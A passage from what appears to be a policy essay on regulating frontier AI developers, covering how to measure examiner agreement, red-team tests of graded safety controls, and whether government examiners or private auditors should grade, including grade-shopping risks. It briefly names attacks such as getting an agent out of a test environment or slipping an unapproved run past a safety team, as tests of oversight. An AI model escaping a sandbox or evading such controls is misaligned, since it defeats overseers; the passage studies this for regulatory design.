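A regulator could measure within a year how often examiners agree. If one team graded six areas of control at each of ten developers, and a second team graded them again without seeing the first team's results, the regulator would have 60 pairs of grades. An agreement rate of 75% would then have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The regulator should also publish kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, because examiners would often agree by chance if most developers got the same grade. If examiners agreed about records but not about the quality of safeguards, the regulator could base penalties on findings about records and use findings about safeguards mainly to decide where to look next.

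Testing whether the grades predict anything is harder, because major incidents are too rare. But the regulator could deliberately cause smaller failures. After the examiners grade each area, a different team would try to break the controls, by getting an unapproved run past the safety team or getting an agent out of a test environment. If the grades are predictive, the controls with better grades should hold more often.

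If the team can break half of poorly graded controls and a fifth of well-graded ones, a test of 30 of each would have roughly a 70% chance of detecting the difference, assuming failures at different developers are independent. Two years of tests would give a clearer answer. The results would show the regulator whether its examiners can distinguish controls that work from controls that only look good in documents, which it can't learn from any of the private schemes. They would not prove that the grades predict catastrophes, because a control that stops a friendly tester may not stop a more capable model.

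### Who should do the grading

The official who examined Marlow worked for the government, but private firms could do much of the same work. Brundage and co-authors (2026) propose independent audits, in which outside experts with secure access to non-public information check a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. Such audits would go further than checking only whether a developer followed its own framework. A government could also license private verifiers and require each developer to hire one.

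| | Government examiners | Independent auditors | Licensed verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Usually the developer | The developer |
| Who chooses the grader | The agency | The developer, unless the law says otherwise | The developer, from an approved list |
| How they get access | Legal powers | A contract or a law | A condition of the licence |
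| Can the developer shop for a grade? | Only by moving to another jurisdiction | Yes | Yes, among the licensed firms |

Private auditing firms can pay engineers more than a government can and can hire quickly, which is a big advantage because so few people understand the technology. A developer may also talk more freely to an auditor who can't fine it.

The main problem with private graders is that the company they grade is usually their customer. There are so few frontier developers that an auditor might have only five large clients. If all five paid the same fee, losing one would cost the auditor a fifth of its income. That risk could lead even an honest auditor to give a client the benefit of the doubt.

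A company can shop for a grade even if every auditor is honest. Suppose Marlow's controls are weak, and each auditor has a 30% chance of passing them by mistake. If Marlow can secretly hire three auditors and publish only the best result, its chance of getting a pass rises to about 66% (1 − 0.7³), assuming the auditors' mistakes are independent. Banks seem to benefit in a similar way from switching regulators. If a pass also protected Marlow in lawsuits, the company would have even more reason to shop for one.

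A legislature could remove most of this incentive without employing every grader itself. The regulator would assign an auditor to each developer and pay the auditor from a compulsory levy. Developers would have to disclose every audit they began, including any they stopped early. The Future of Life Institute already surveys companies about their financial and commercial ties to outside evaluators, and a regulator could require the same information by law. The regulator could also have a second firm repeat a few audits each year, and withdraw work from auditors who repeatedly miss problems that the second firm finds.

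Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, so it will have to decide early how much choice developers get over their auditors. It would be a mistake to let them choose freely and look for signs of leniency only later, because a lenient audit looks the same as a good one until the company has an accident.

Government examiners avoid the customer problem but have all the other problems bank examiners have, including political pressure and a shortage of skills. It would make sense for private specialists to repeat technical tests and for officials to interview staff, set the grade and order changes. An auditor can report that Marlow's safety team approves runs too late, but only an official with legal powers can stop the next run. The agency would still need someone who understands the tests well enough to tell when a specialist is wrong.
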